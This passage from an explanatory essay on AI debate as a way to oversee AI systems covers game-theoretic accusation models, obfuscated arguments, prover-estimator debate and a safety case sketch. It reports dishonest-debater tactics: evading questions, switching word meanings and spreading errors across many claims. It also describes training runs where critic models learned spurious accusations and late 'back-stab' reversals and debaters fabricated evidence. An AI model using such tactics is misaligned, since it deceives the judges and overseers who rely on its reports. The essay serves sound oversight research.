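With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.25, no penalty is needed if *v* is 0.3, because a false accusation earns only 0.25 on average. If *f* is 0.7, the same reward lowers the range of suitable penalties to between 1.33 and 2.5. A reward of 0.75 would deter false accusations without any penalty, but a true accusation would then earn the critic only 0.05 more than a concession. If the reward were above 0.8, the critic would concede everything, including the faulty arguments it was supposed to expose. As long as conceding earns less than an accepted accusation, a suitable penalty still exists only if *t* is greater than *f*.

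Rewarding only correct concessions would be better, but that requires knowing which arguments are sound, and a judge who knew that would not need a critic. Rewarding concessions can also make the debate no longer zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn that debaters then have an incentive to collude by keeping quiet about each other's faults.

### Cheap talk and checkable claims

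Economists studied similar problems long before AI debate. They call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself change the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot verify it. The founding model is in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver needs to know, and the receiver's decision affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, then in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but showed that the theorem is correct.

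Suppose the damage to a bridge is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The town wants to spend that amount on repairs, the contractor always wants it to spend 0.1 more, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the spending and its ideal. The contractor can convey only whether the damage is below or above 0.3. The town spends 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above", the midpoints of the two intervals. A contractor who finds damage of exactly 0.3 would like the town to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. The contractor cannot credibly be more precise, because the town would have to allow for exaggeration. If the contractor wanted at least 0.25 more than the town, the town would learn nothing.

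According to game theory lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, when two sides have exactly opposed interests, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as babbling, in which messages carry no information. The interests of a critic and a judge partly overlap, since both want the judge to accept a true accusation. But the critic wants the judge to accept a false one just as much. If the judge cannot check anything, a dishonest critic can use the same words as an honest one, to the same effect, so *t* equals *f* and no penalty for rejected accusations can separate the two.

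Competition between senders helps more when the receiver can verify what they disclose. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition brings out all the relevant information. They found that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision maker may not need competition. If a car seller shows the service record but not the accident record, such a buyer can assume the worst. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or ill-informed decision maker, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

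The model behind that last result lets parties hide information but not fake it. A seller may leave out the accident record but may not invent an accident for a competitor's car. The result therefore seems to support AI debate, where interests are as opposed as possible, as a way to bring out true accusations that nobody would otherwise make, but it doesn't cover false ones.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked which rules of debate lead to the fewest mistakes when the listener has little time. In their model, five facts each favour one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. Both debaters know all five facts, but the listener can hear only two arguments. Debaters may not lie or argue against themselves.

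There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If one debater speaks and wins by presenting any two favourable facts, the listener is wrong in 10 of them. The best rule for a single speaker accepts only certain pairs and reduces the mistakes to four. Adding a second debater who replies to the first reduces them to three under the best rule. If the two debaters speak at the same time, even the best rule gives five mistakes, one more than with a single speaker.

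Under the best of these rules, the same fact can be a good reply to one argument and a poor reply to another, even though all five facts matter equally. If the first debater cites fact 1, only fact 2 is a winning reply. The listener infers that a debater who replied with fact 3 did not have fact 2. People seem to reason similarly. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 62 students how best to respond, in a debate about the world's capital cities, to evidence that education had declined in Amsterdam. The students could cite improvements in Brussels, Mexico City, Manila or Cairo, and 78% chose Brussels.

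The paper also briefly mentions the rule closest to an accusation. The first debater claims that three facts are favourable, and may be lying. The second debater wins only by proving that one of them is not favourable. This rule produces no mistakes, although the listener checks at most one fact. If the first debater has three favourable facts, no accusation can succeed. Otherwise, any list of three must contain a false claim, which the second debater can expose. The rule works because the listener accepts every true accusation and no false one. Glazer and Rubinstein also cite Lipman and Seppi (1995), who argued that much weaker powers of proof can be enough for a listener to trust one party until the other refutes it.

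### Lies that cost something

Liars often face some penalty even when nobody can prove the lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a penalty to the cheap-talk model. The sender wants to seem better than it is, and bigger lies bring a larger penalty. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts what it hears. A sender who told the truth would therefore seem worse than it was. One of Kartik's examples is stock analysts whose firms do business with the companies they rate.

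Claims approach the truth as the penalty for lying grows and become extremely inflated as it shrinks. But under any finite penalty, some senders at the top of the range still make the same highest claims, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. The accusation model leaves out exaggeration because its critic can say only "faulty" or "sound", while a real critic could call a small gap in a proof a fatal error. A penalty that grows with the size of the lie would probably reduce exaggeration but not eliminate it.

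The cost in Kartik's model depends on the truth and on what the sender says, whereas the penalty *c* depends on what the judge believes. An honest critic sometimes incurs *c* because the judge rejects some true accusations, so *c* has an upper limit. Kartik mentions random tax audits as one source of lying costs, and an audit can avoid that limit. Suppose an auditor who is always right examines 5% of accusations, whatever the judge decided, and fines the critic for each false one. With *f* at 0.8, any fine above 0.8/0.05 = 16 makes false accusations unprofitable. True accusations are never fined, so the audit works even when *t* is also 0.8 and no penalty for rejection would work. The audit needs an auditor who can establish the truth, perhaps at great expense. A developer might find one for disputed steps in mathematics, but probably not for a claim about why the proposer described an accident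 before two inspections.

Detecting only some lies can be enough to make a sender fully honest. In the model in *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019), the sender and receiver have partly aligned interests, and the receiver gets a private warning with probability *p* whenever the sender lies. Full honesty is then possible in equilibrium, even when *p* is below one half. However, raising *p* can sometimes make full honesty impossible. If the sender can make only precise statements, full honesty is possible when *p* is 1 and for some middling values, but not for values just below 1. Balbuzanov finds that if vague statements are allowed, full honesty is possible whenever *p* is high enough.

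A judge who catches 40% of false accusations may not be good enough. Balbuzanov's model never flags an honest sender as lying, but real judges also reject some true accusations. And once the argument turns out to be sound, a critic rewarded only for winning does not even partly share the judge's interest in the truth.

### False accusation in politics

The closest published model of accusation itself is Dziuda and Howell's *Political Scandal* (2021), in which two parties know something about the conduct of an elected official who belongs to one of them. The opposing party can accuse the official, truthfully or not, and the official's own party can support the accusation or deny it. Voters then decide whether to remove the official. Each party weighs the effect on the official's career against its own reputation for honesty, so the possible loss of reputation acts as a penalty for lying.

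Dziuda and Howell prove that scandals become more common and less informative as the parties become more polarised. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, polarisation brings out more real misconduct as well as more baseless accusations. The accusation model gives the same result if the prize for an accepted accusation grows while the penalty stays at 1. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.25, true accusations become worthwhile when the prize exceeds 0.25, and false ones when it exceeds 3. As the prize grows, the critic is therefore useful to the judge at first, but above 3 it gains by accusing indiscriminately.

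A partisan scandal damages both parties' reputations but does little harm to the accused official, and unpopular officials may even gain support if their party's denial is strong enough. Officials have less reason to behave well when they expect their party to defend them and their opponents to attack them whatever they do. A proposer in AI debate is in a similar position when the critic always alleges manipulation and the judge can barely tell true accusations from false ones.

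In AI debate, reputation doesn't deter false accusations. The debaters' interests are completely opposed, and a judge that reads each debate afresh has no record of who made false accusations before. Giving the judge a critic's past accusations and the verdicts on them might help, but that record would be only as reliable as the verdicts, unless someone had checked them independently.

### When debate favours the truth

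Kovařík and Carey developed one of the first game-theoretic models of AI debate. In their general framework, two debaters who know the state of the world each choose an answer and then argue. The judge may perform one experiment before rewarding them. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if debaters who play optimally give only correct answers.

Kovařík and Carey study a simplified model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each, for *N* rounds. The judge updates correctly on each feature, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. The debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie, and the judge could test it and penalise the liar. The model therefore excludes false accusations about the facts,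 on the grounds that a perfect test would deter them.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, debate is truth-promoting, because an honest debater has time to reveal them all. If it depends on even one more, the debate's result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble even though nobody lies.

A question is unfair when one side needs more time than the other to make its case. Suppose a five-round debate is about whether all ten bolts in a bridge are sound, and the judge starts by giving each bolt an independent 50% chance of being sound. The honest debater can show that five bolts are sound, while the opponent uses its turns to discuss something irrelevant, such as the paint. At the end, the judge sees only a 1 in 32 chance that the other five are sound.

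Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether the number of cracked bolts is odd, each newly revealed crack reverses the answer. If cracks are also rare, the judge is confident after each one that there are no more to come, so the judge's confident answer is wrong about half the time.

Distracting evidence comes closest to a misleading accusation. Suppose two debaters are arguing about whether a bridge is safe. One reveals an unlikely problem, such as a broken main beam, and the judge becomes much less confident that the bridge is safe. The other then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix, such as that engineers have already replaced the beam. Both statements are true, and together they leave the judge's belief unchanged, but the honest debater has lost a turn. In a worse version, the honest debater needs several turns to explain away one statement. A dishonest debater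 can keep this up until the judge runs out of patience.

In this model, running the debate again with the speaking order reversed can reveal such failures. If optimal play would leave the judge at 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other, at least one of those answers is wrong by at least 0.2. But a small difference doesn't show that the answers are right. In the example of the ten bolts, the judge ends at 1 in 32 whoever speaks first, even though the correct answer is yes.

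Debates avoid the problem of order when the features are independent pieces of evidence, like separate pros and cons of a car, because their weights add up. Each side presents its strongest points, and the judge can stop once the losing side has too little left to catch up. The judge is still naive in treating the evidence as if it had arrived by chance, when each debater has picked it to win. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, by contrast, draws conclusions from what a debater chose not to say.

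Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their model leaves things out. A meta-debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly might counter stalling and manipulation, but they note that fairness may be harder to judge than the original question. They suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities, and studying whether debate then fails gradually or suddenly, but they do not do this themselves. They also expect manipulation that a simple model cannot represent. A debater might find a "bug" in a human judge, or try bribes and threats, which need only be believable to work.

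### Later models with fallible judges

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) treat competitive debate as cheap talk and show that for any judge there is an equilibrium in which the debaters' messages carry no information about the answer. In the worst equilibrium, a judge who makes the best possible use of the debate does exactly as well as one who ignores it. The proof doesn't establish that real debates reach this equilibrium, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which debate was informative.

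They also note that real judges can do worse than this bound. In their tests, pairs of language models debated whether another model's answer contained a mistake. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone, on a measure that gives most weight to catching mistakes. The debaters often fabricated evidence or made overconfident claims. These results are consistent with debate making a judge worse, but they don't test this directly, because the better model working alone may simply be a better judge than the one that read the debate.

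More turns need not help a rational judge who cannot check the claims. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models an expert and a quack who speak at the same time to a judge who doesn't know which is which. In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert reports the truth and the quack makes a random claim. A more elaborate exchange between the two cannot improve on this.

A judge who makes random mistakes is easier to deal with. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) models human judgement as an oracle whose answers vary by chance. In its protocol, which Holland and colleagues built on, the critic may challenge any probability the proposer reports. The verifier settles a challenge by averaging many samples of the oracle's answer to that step, and the debater found to be wrong loses the debate. Averaging makes a false accusation very unlikely to succeed. If the verifier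 accepted 99% of true accusations and 1% of false ones, any penalty from about 0.01 to 99 in the accusation model would deter false accusations without deterring true ones.

In the published version, reaching this accuracy can take tens of millions of samples for a single accusation, even when the final result is only moderately sensitive to errors in the steps. A developer could probably manage with far fewer, since such constants are chosen to make a proof work, but nobody could ask people the same question even a thousand times. The 2023 paper also leaves open whether debate can work if the oracle gives arbitrary wrong answers to a random selection of questions. A critic who seeks out the judge's errors would make that selection far from random.

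The protocol by Li and colleagues gives the strongest guarantee about incentives. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so neither gains by making a false accusation. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that Bob has some winning reply to any dishonest strategy of Alice's, and that reply could depend on her strategy in complicated ways that Bob might not discover in training. The new guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas one that held only on average could still leave a few questions on which dishonesty helps. But it relies on a judge whose answers define what is correct. Li and colleagues argue that further progress will require theorists to stop treating human judgement as a black box.

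Letting the debaters agree is another way to rely less on a weak judge. In the model of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), debate always ends in disagreement, so the judge has to choose between two answers. A judge who can hardly tell which side is right will choose correctly about half the time at best. If the two AI systems can change their minds and agree, the judge can adopt their shared answer and has to choose only when they still differ. Concession then has a value that it lacks in zero-sum debate, but the risk of collusion also returns.

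## Accusations that are true but cannot be demonstrated

A physicist shown plans for a perpetual motion machine knows they contain a mistake, because no such machine can work, but may need hours to find it. In a debate against the inventor, the physicist could honestly say only that there is a flaw somewhere in the plans. A critic with no case could say the same about a sound design. If a judge accepts such accusations, dishonest critics can use them against any argument, but dismissing them all means dismissing some that are true.

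Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in late 2019, when they had people play the AI systems in a debate. They kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from winning, and most of the changes helped an honest debater expose a particular kind of trick. None helped a debater who knew the opponent was wrong but couldn't find the error.

### Physics debates before a lay judge

As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues recount in *Writeup*, two debaters who understood a physics question well argued before a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and had to be honest throughout. The other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays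 the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.)

At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages, and the team planned to measure how often online workers picked the right answer. The workers rushed, and the team then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The team's target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most 10 minutes. They wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, not one only a statistical test could detect.

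Dishonest debaters won by evading questions. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, the opponent pretended not to know what uneven density meant, then asked a new question to take control of the conversation. Dishonest debaters also broke problems down wrongly, so that individually true claims led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who could only attack this framing did worse than one who had first made a constructive argument.

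### Rules that make an accusation stick

The team divided debates into rounds so that a debater could no longer escape an objection by changing the subject. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round, by which time the dispute should be narrow.

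But the rule does little to discourage false objections. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should make any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. They also weren't sure what a judge should infer when a debater concedes an objection, because that depends on when debaters find it worthwhile to concede.

Narrowing the debate also gives a dishonest debater a new way to mislead, because their claims can all be true but misleading together. The honest debater has to choose one claim to attack, and none of them is false. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a rule they call meta-debate. Every round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can choose to continue the debate on that question.

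In the bridge debate, the critic could use this question to argue that one accident and two good inspections don't justify replacing the bridge. The rule moves the dispute to the meta level but limits it to whether the claims support the answer, so nobody has to decide what the proposer intended. That may be no easier to judge than the original question, and a dishonest critic can also use the rule to dispute a fair summary.

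Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose total displacement doesn't change, or only the ice, whose displacement does increase. The dishonest debater could switch to the ice alone if challenged on whether displacement increased, then back to the whole iceberg if challenged on whether the water would spill. Explaining this trick within the 250-character limit worked only some of the time.

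The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument will be attacked, so it can't pick the convenient answer when asked whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If it answers only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers both, the honest debater points out that the air escapes rather than sinking. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

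Cross-examination lets the judge compare two quotations to check a complaint about how the opponent argues. The judge is also told to assume that one debater is perfectly honest, so compelling evidence of one lie is enough to decide the debate. In the complexity-theoretic model, where the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

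People cannot be copied as AI systems can, so when an opponent's answer surprised them, the human debaters went back to an earlier point and replayed the debate. This required good faith on both sides. Barnes and colleagues also proposed a version for teams of two, but had not tested it. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. Alice's partner then tries to tell which answer came from Bob's partner, and a correct guess wins the debate.

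Readers of the post soon found ways to abuse the team version with false accusations. One noted that a blind guess is right half the time. Even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a team that expected to convince the judge less than half the time would do better to accuse its opponents of inconsistency, whether or not the accusation was true. Another reader suggested that any difference between the two answers should settle the matter, but then realized that an accuser could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree.

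Cross-examination may also cause problems in training, because it rewards an AI system for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with other copies. Barnes and colleagues thought the resulting game had no equilibrium.

Two smaller rules dealt with looping and overconfidence. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. A debater who claims to be 99.99% sure of something that is only 98% likely will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time, so the team scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities instead of on wins.

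### A flaw that nobody can find

All of these rules assume that the honest debater knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Elizabeth Barnes found a case where the honest debater didn't know, while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

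Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large, secret primes. The debate is about whether the number has any smaller prime factors, and it goes like this:

1. Both debaters know that it does. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors.
2. The dishonest debater says that it doesn't, and splits this claim in two: there is no prime factor below some number *X*, and there is none above it. The debater chooses *X* so that each half seems equally likely to be false.
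3. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false. Saying reliably which one would require knowing where the factors are, and no known algorithm can find them efficiently.
4. The honest debater has to guess. The dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two, and the honest debater guesses again.

After ten splits there are 1,024 possible ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor, so the honest debater's chance of ending up in one of those is about 1 in 500. The debate nearly always ends on a range that contains no factors, and the judge finds the dishonest debater's last claim true. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, Bob could work out which of Alice's totals was wrong, so each halving brought him closer to her mistake.

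The honest debater can support the right answer with the result of the fast test and a proof that the test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can respond to this proof in the same way, by claiming that at least one step must be wrong but not knowing which. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, an opponent who insists it has a hidden flaw, and no flaw in the steps that anyone checks. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. To tell them apart, the judge would have to check so many steps that there would be little point in the debate.

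Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. A judge could probably learn that mistakes in a proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find any mistakes is better evidence that the proof is sound. They were more worried about the physics questions, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. To construct one, they pick a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defend those two claims in the same way. Repeating this spreads the error across so many claims that each one is very likely to be true.

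Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. Barnes and Christiano give two examples that had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim at the bottom of the argument. Yet a judge who is 99% sure of each of 60 independent claims should be only 55% sure that all of them are true. It can therefore be reasonable to say that an argument probably contains a flaw even when it has none.

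In the accusation model, *t* and *f* are nearly equal for such vague accusations, so any penalty that deters the dishonest critic also silences the physicist.

A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated in this way. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but have no argument that a layperson could follow. So this meta-level debate can fail even with an unbiased judge, because the expert's evidence is experience that they cannot put into words.

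Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough that a random search would find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make them wrong. In complexity terms, this reduces what debate can decide from NEXP to MA, roughly the problems whose proofs are short enough to write out in full and check with some randomness. Their evidence comes from a small group working on a few physics questions. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws their debaters missed, so it is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would arise elsewhere.

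### Testing whether the proposer knows

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores one way to help the honest critic, which is to make a different accusation provable. The critic may not know which range contains a factor, but can still show that the proposer doesn't know either. The critic multiplies two primes and asks a copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The critic knows the answer because it chose the primes. A wrong answer shows that the copy claims knowledge it doesn't have. If the copy says it can't tell, that casts doubt on the proposer's confident claims about the original number.

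This works only when the critic can make up solved problems that look just like the ones in the debate. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input with a required output takes a huge amount of trial and error. A critic cannot make up a solved problem of this kind without doing that search. If the critic's problems look even slightly unusual, the proposer may also recognise them and admit ignorance only on those.

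### Doubt instead of accusation

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to name a flaw. The proposer, called the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses a sub-claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

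Suppose Alice, the prover, defends a false claim with ten sub-claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob, the estimator, can express the physicist's accusation in numbers by saying that the main claim is false while still giving each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true.

Alice now has to find fault with one of Bob's numbers, which makes her the accuser. In a simplified version with one round, she picks a sub-claim and the judge checks it. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. A baseless accusation therefore gains her nothing on average, whether she says 90% is too low or too high, because she is in effect betting at Bob's odds.

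The full protocol has several rounds. In all but the last, it settles Alice's bets by checking whether Bob's probability for a claim is consistent with the probabilities he later gives to its parts. In the last round, it compares Bob's probability with human judgement. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate earns back everything she lost earlier.

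But a dishonest Bob could give the same numbers in response to a sound argument. If all ten sub-claims are true, Bob can reject the main claim completely while being off by only 0.1 on each sub-claim. If each sub-claim has ten sub-claims of its own, he could be off by only 0.01 on each of those. The protocol therefore requires the honest argument to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is changed from its true value with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*.

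A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 10. In the earlier example of a claim that rests on a majority of 99 papers, *ρ* is 50 if only 50 papers support it, because a single bad paper would overturn the majority. If 66 papers support it, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn it, and *ρ* is just under 4. A low *ρ* means the conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and would still hold if some of them were wrong.

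### What the theorem promises

The main theorem covers debates with *d* rounds and has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every sub-question correctly and her argument is *ρ*-stable, honesty earns her an average of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1), however powerful Bob is.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, multiplied by 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1), plus a small error *η*. This Bob doesn't need vastly more computing power than Alice, and her arguments don't have to be stable.

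Together these imply that Alice answers almost all questions correctly at equilibrium if she commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026, after three new co-authors found and fixed an error in how the original theorem defined stability. The newer protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of stable problems.

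Under the second part of the theorem, if Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it by doubting everything a little, even when the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. Barnes and Christiano had asked for a way to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. Prover-estimator debate can do this only if the honest argument is stable, and otherwise rejects both. The long chains of claims in the physics debates might well have been unstable.

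How much this matters depends on how often a correct answer has a stable argument that the prover can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most problems involve either mathematical claims or claims based on many separate observations. Mathematical claims often depend on every step, but debaters could support them with proofs that a computer can check. Claims based on many separate observations may be stable enough for prover-estimator debate.

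The theorem's conditions are also strict. With five rounds and a *ρ* of 4, it guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions only if two conditions each fail on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million: she can answer every sub-question, and her argument is stable. The computation Bob needs grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims in each round. With ten sub-claims, one factor in the formula is 2^30, or about a billion. These are worst-case bounds, so real debaters might need much less.

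A more basic limitation is that Bob might not discover his winning strategy in training. The proof builds his probabilities through a long series of corrections, each requiring knowledge of the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure on questions that are too hard to check. In practice, Bob would have to learn good probabilities from the rewards in the debates.

### What the judge must still get right

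The judge now only has to answer one narrow question at the end of a debate, but this theorem, like the earlier ones, assumes the answer is correct. If the bridge debate ended with the question of whether the proposer's framing was fair, the theorem would treat the judge's opinion as the truth, however much the framing had influenced that opinion.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined this assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and the system here is an AI that does AI research inside the company that built it. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate and lists what a developer would have to show. One requirement is "good human input", which means that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that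 debates put to them.

UK AISI is mainly concerned about systematic errors by the judge. A developer could run trial debates on mathematics and compare the judges' answers with the correct ones, but judges who do well on mathematics may do worse on questions without an answer key. It is also unclear how low the error rate would have to be. The sketch describes good human input as probably one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. It leaves blank the space for evidence that arguments will be stable enough.

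The sketch also notes that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination. A prover could change a term's meaning between sub-claims, and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim might not notice. That was the trick in the iceberg debate. The protocol deals with flaws that nobody can locate, but drops the cross-examination that exposed shifting definitions. UK AISI hopes that later protocols can combine the two.

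### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) implemented prover-estimator debate with language models. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. The two debated multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and larger AI models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, in keeping with the theory's requirement that the estimator adapt to the prover.

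Neither role learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its probabilities remained erratic. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou describe the agents as settling into degenerate strategies that either exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information. Their measurements fit the second description better, since the prover barely changed from its starting model. They remark that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well.

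They argue that the failure is structural, because training may not be able to reach an equilibrium that exists on paper. That is a fair point about the theorem, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The prover had about 20 updates over at most 100 batches. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters also failed to show clear learning, but the largest lasted only 120 batches, so it reveals little about what a bigger model could learn with enough training. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave everything a probability near 50%. Models this small could not play the game properly, and by late 2026 they were far behind the systems that developers would want to supervise.

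One result does count against the protocol. The estimator didn't learn to give good probabilities even when Guan and Hou trained it directly on the stand-in judge's verdicts about individual sub-claims, which is more help than the protocol provides. But those verdicts were noisy. Guan and Hou say their results do not refute prover-estimator debate, and they did not test it on obfuscated arguments. That test would require models that can break a claim into relevant parts, and a set of arguments in which researchers have deliberately hidden flaws.

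## Training runs in which critics learned to accuse falsely

Guan and Hou's debaters learned too little to deceive anyone. Two larger projects from 2026 trained debaters on mathematics problems with an answer key. These debaters did improve, and in both projects the critics learned to attack correct solutions. The judge in one project rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on, while the judge's verdicts in the other stayed reliable as long as the critic had to be brief.

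### Harsh critiques and late reversals

Wells and colleagues ran the first project, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent with their own. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition math problems. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge decided whether it was valid. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic spoke again, so the critic spoke last in both versions.

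For comparison, the team also trained proposers without a critic. It rewarded some for convincing the judge, which it expected to work worst, and others for matching the answer key, which it expected to work best. Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, debate performed between these two methods, as the team had hoped. With a copy of the Qwen model as judge, all four methods performed about the same.

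Both judges' verdicts got worse over the same period. After about 50 training steps of the longer debate, the Llama judge agreed with the answer key much less often, mainly because it rejected more correct proposals. In the accusation model's terms, *f*, the chance that the judge accepts a false accusation, was rising. The Qwen judge, which had classified proposals almost perfectly at the start, declined more slowly and by less.

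The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. A typical spurious critique was that the proposal "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". A critic can say this about any solution, because the complaint doesn't require naming a wrong step.

In the longer debates, the critic also learned what the team called a back-stab. It agreed in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, then declared the proposal incorrect in its last turn. The proposer could reply only between those turns, before the critic had raised any objection.

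### Why the proposals improved anyway

Proposers kept improving even when the judge was likely to reject whatever they wrote, partly because of how they were trained. The team ran eight debates on each problem and reinforced a proposal if it earned more than the average of the eight. If the judge accepts 10% of correct proposals and 2% of wrong ones, a correct proposal still earns 0.08 more on average than a wrong one, so training favours correct proposals.

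That difference is a weak signal. If the judge accepted 90% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones, the difference would be 0.8, and detecting the smaller difference as reliably would take roughly 60 times as many debates. If the critic learned to defeat correct and wrong proposals equally often, the difference would be zero, and training would no longer reward the proposer more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

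It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the critic, because accuracy rose without one too. The team had limited every piece of writing, including the debaters' private reasoning, to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Learning to finish a problem within that limit might raise accuracy under almost any reward.

Wells and colleagues present the results as an early progress update. The curves come from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the proposer-only prompts. The rise in false accusations is easier to believe than the benefit to proposers, because the rise appeared with both judges and in both the transcripts and the statistics.

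### Two proposed repairs

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. First, the critic always gains by persuading the judge that the proposal is wrong, and nothing rewards it for honesty. Second, the critic speaks last. They suggest fixing the first with a large penalty whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious, and the second by making final statements simultaneous.

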